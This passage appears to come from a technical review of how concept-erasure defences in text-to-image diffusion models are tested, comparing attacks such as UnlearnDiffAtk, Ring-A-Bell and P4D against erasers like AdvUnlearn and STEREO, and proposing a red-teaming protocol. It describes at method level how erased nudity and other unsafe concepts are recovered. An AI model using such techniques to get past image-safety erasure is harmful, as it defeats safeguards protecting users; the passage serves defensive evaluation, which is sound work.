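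The prompts and the detector settings probably explain part of the drop in the attack's success rate. Zhang and colleagues used 142 prompts. Srivatsan and colleagues used 95, and a quarter of these produced no detectable nudity on the unerased model without an attack. Both groups used NudeNet, but Srivatsan and colleagues counted only four of its labels, while Zhang and colleagues don't say which labels they counted. The attack's success rate against ESD was also about two fifths lower in the STEREO test, so that test was easier for erasers in general, but the rate against AdvUnlearn was more than four fifths lower.

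The two groups may also have attacked different versions of AdvUnlearn. Srivatsan and colleagues list the fast variant in their comparison of training times, but don't say which version they attacked. The fast variant is less resistant to UnlearnDiffAtk than the standard one, so attacking it should have raised the score instead of lowering it. The 3.40 percent also doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 95. Three out of 88 would fit, since the table cuts off decimals instead of rounding them, and RACE's 30.68 percent fits 27 out of 88. Some prompts may therefore be missing from the count.

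The CCE results make the disagreement harder to explain. An easier set of prompts or a stricter detector should have lowered CCE's success rate too, but it rose from 39 to 66 percent. The fast variant might explain some of the increase, and so might the learned vectors, which the two groups searched for separately.

A fairly small experiment could settle much of this. It would run both papers' learned vectors on both sets of prompts, with the same AdvUnlearn checkpoint and detector throughout, to see whether changing the vectors or the prompts changes the score.

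Papers report different scores even for the same unerased model. On the full set of 4,703 test prompts from which both groups drew, *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports 646 NudeNet detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4 at a confidence threshold of 0.6. The STEREO paper, which takes its baseline figures from the MACE paper, reports 743. A difference of about a hundred detections between two erasers could therefore come entirely from differences in measurement.

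### What no successes on 95 prompts can rule out

Ring-A-Bell never succeeded against AdvUnlearn in the STEREO paper's test. Suppose the attack's true success rate on prompts of this kind is $p$, and each prompt is an independent trial. The chance of 95 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{95}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result can't rule out at 95 percent confidence:

$$(1-p)^{95}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/95}\approx 0.031$$

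So even if every attack fails, the true success rate could be as high as about 3.1 percent. Tests on objects and styles often use only 50 prompts, which raises that limit to 5.8 percent. Bringing it below 1 percent would take 299 prompts with no successful attack.

A low rate can still be a serious problem if attackers can keep trying. If an attack works 2 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is

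$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

At the 3.1 percent that the perfect score left open, it would be 96 percent.

Both calculations depend on the trials being independent, which they often aren't. Suppose an attack always works on 2 percent of prompts and never on the rest. Its average success rate is again 2 percent, but trying the same prompt 100 times works no better than trying it once. Real erasers are somewhere in between. Zhang, Jia and colleagues found that random changes to the starting noise could get past ESD without any search, so repeated attempts help on at least some prompts. A tester should therefore report both how often a single picture shows the concept and how often a prompt succeeds at least once in a stated number of tries.

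Making more pictures doesn't always add independent evidence. Srivatsan and colleagues made 500 pictures, but all from a single learned vector. Running the search for a vector ten times and making 50 pictures from each result would give much more evidence about the attack.

### Success rates rise with the attacker's budget

A small test can also fail because the attack stopped too early. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante tested this on SD-Turbo in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They erased sexual content with ESD, UCE and TraSCE, which steers generation without training. They then ran the attacks MMA, P4D and Ring-A-Bell with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and five random seeds for each budget. The table gives success rates in percent.

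| Eraser | 100 queries | 10,000 queries | 10,000 queries, highest seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| UCE | 0 | 65 | 80 |
| TraSCE | 0 | 60 | 80 |

With 100 queries, all three erasers looked perfect. With 10,000, ESD looked far better than the other two, and the rates were still rising. The results also varied more between seeds at larger budgets, so one long run can be misleading too. (The paper defines ASR as a share of prompts, which wouldn't rise just because the attacker tried more prompts. The extra budget presumably paid for longer searches.)

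None of these erasers is adversarially trained. A robust eraser's curve might rise more slowly or level off sooner, and that would be good evidence of real protection.

### What the certificate guarantees

Mansi, Marzari and Leofante propose a certificate that gives an upper bound on how often a model produces a concept after erasure. A simple classifier finds the direction in embedding space that best separates prompts with the concept from prompts without it. The method then takes 600 prompts about the concept that were not used in classifier training. In each trial, it moves one prompt's embedding a random distance along that direction.

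A second classifier then judges whether the moved embedding still expresses the concept. If it does, the erased model draws a picture from it, and a third classifier looks for the concept in the picture. The bound is

$$p\;\le\;\hat p_1+\hat p_2+\hat e_1+\hat e_2+0.04$$

with 99 percent confidence. Here $p$ is the true probability that the model produces the concept, $\hat p_1$ is the share of moved embeddings that no longer expressed the concept, and $\hat p_2$ is the share of pictures that showed it. The bound includes $\hat p_1$ because the method cautiously treats every lost embedding as a possible failure. $\hat e_1$ and $\hat e_2$ are the measured error rates of the two classifiers that act as judges.

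The last term, 0.04, allows for sampling error. The method needs $\ln(1/\delta)/2\varepsilon^2$ samples to keep the chance of underestimating a rate by more than $\varepsilon$ to at most $\delta$. That comes to 138,156 embeddings and 12,270 pictures per concept. A run takes 25 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 114 for P4D.

For violence on the unerased SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, the bound is

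$$0.268+0.158+0.134+0.137+0.04=0.737$$

The classifier found violence in only 15.8 percent of the pictures, so most of the 73.7 percent comes from lost embeddings and classifier errors. The researchers call this a loose bound.

They certified six ordinary erasers on two models (SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo) and three kinds of concept (art styles, celebrities and unsafe content), which makes 36 combinations. The bound was higher than every attack's success rate in 32 of them. On average, it was about 11 percentage points above the most successful attack's rate.

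The researchers read these gaps as risk that the attacks had missed. That may be partly true, but an upper bound that includes classifier errors will usually be higher than an attack's score even if the attack missed nothing. In celebrity tests on SD-Turbo, the best attack on an eraser called SSD reached 13.3 percent and the upper bound was 65.2 percent, so the true rate could be anywhere in between.

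In the other four combinations, an attack's success rate exceeded the bound. For art styles erased with MACE on SD-Turbo, P4D succeeded 50.2 percent of the time, against a bound of 42.7 percent. The researchers note that the successful prompts were mostly gibberish, which their chosen direction could miss. They call such prompts unrealistic, but P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk tend to produce them.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only random movements along one direction around 600 prompts. Within that set, it limits the average failure rate, not the worst case. The paper's definition of $p$ supports only this average bound, although the paper describes the bound as holding uniformly over the whole neighbourhood of the concept. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so even a very low certified rate could leave some embeddings that defeat the eraser every time.

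Certificates for image classifiers have a similar limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes how Ghiasi and colleagues got past certified defences with their Shadow Attack, which makes changes that are larger than the certificate covers but still hard to see.

Some of the published bounds also look lower than the formula allows. On SD-Turbo, the two judging classifiers were 94.2 and 93.1 percent accurate, so their errors add almost 13 points to the 4 points for sampling error. But the average bound for art styles erased with UCE is 5.1 percent. Unless the classifiers were almost perfect on those styles, this figure must leave out part of this error.

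The approach is still promising. A certificate for AdvUnlearn or STEREO would be more useful if it covered several directions and the worst case in a small region, but that would be much harder to compute.

### Looking for traces inside the model

A tester can also look for the concept in the denoiser's internal activity, as Shi and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders. Their main comparison covered six erasers and 13 concepts. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as the same scene with a cat or a dog. They trained the autoencoders only on the original model's activity, so that the same features could describe both the original and erased models.

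For each case, they combined the original responses of 30 weakened features into one fixed signal and added it at every step. They counted the concept as recovered if this signal beat a random one by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test.

By this standard, they recovered the concept in 40 of 67 cases, including 26 of 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos. They tried two ways of choosing the layers, which recovered 22 and 37 cases separately, and the total is higher because it takes the better result for each case after the fact. Their follow-up test on the concept of cats, erased with UCE, fell short of the 20-point threshold.

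Some pictures also counted as successes only because a classifier labelled them as cats, such as those showing cat fur without a cat. Three people judged a sample from the same eraser and found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 with the random signal.

A successful recovery shows that the erased denoiser still responds to the signal, but not that it kept the concept, since the signal came from the original model. Adding the signal to a model that never learned about cats would help settle whether it did. A successful recovery also doesn't show that some prompt or embedding could have the same effect, so the recovery rate isn't an attack success rate.

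A failed attempt to recover a concept proves even less. The sparse features rarely restored the styles of Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner, but adding the average difference between prompts with and without the style brought back their brushwork. An auditor who tried only the sparse features might have wrongly concluded that these styles had been erased.

Shi and colleagues didn't test AdvUnlearn, RECE or STEREO. Their audit would reveal little about AdvUnlearn, because it keeps the original denoiser. It would be more useful for STEREO, where it could help show whether the denoiser lost its response to the concept or only stopped receiving the right signal from the text.

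### A test protocol

These problems suggest a protocol with six parts.

1. State the attacker's access before testing. For a hosted service, say whether users can upload pictures or choose the starting noise, and measure the budget in pictures. For published weights, measure it in computing time and include fine-tuning.

2. Hold out whole attack routes, and keep them out of design decisions as well as training. AdvUnlearn never trained on UnlearnDiffAtk, but Zhang and colleagues chose the weight on the retained prompts by trading image quality against attack success. UnlearnDiffAtk was their standard attack, so it probably influenced the design. A stricter test would choose every setting using prompt attacks, then run the embedding, image and noise attacks once, at the end.

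3. Raise the budget until the success rate levels off, for example by a factor of ten at a time, and repeat each search with several seeds. If the rate is still rising when the money runs out, publish the curve and call the last point a lower bound. Use one detector to guide the search and another to count successes, as Komaei Koma and colleagues did with NudeNet and OpenNSFW2.

4. Include controls. Run every attack on the unerased model and on plain ESD with the same prompts and detector, so that readers can tell an easy test from a good eraser. If the attack supplies a picture, noise or an internal signal, also try it without optimisation and on a model that never learned the concept. Pair searches that use gradients with searches that don't, to check for masking.

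5. Report what happened to unrelated concepts, especially close neighbours of the erased one. An average such as FID can hide the loss of a few objects. Publish the checkpoint, the prompts and the detector's labels and thresholds too, along with the number of successes and trials behind each percentage.

6. Let someone other than the eraser's authors design an attack. Give them the weights, the training code and enough time to study the method, and reward them for breaking it. The designers of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had tried to attack their own work, so good intentions aren't enough. If the outsider fails, publish what they tried and how much computing time they used, so that the next attacker can start from there.
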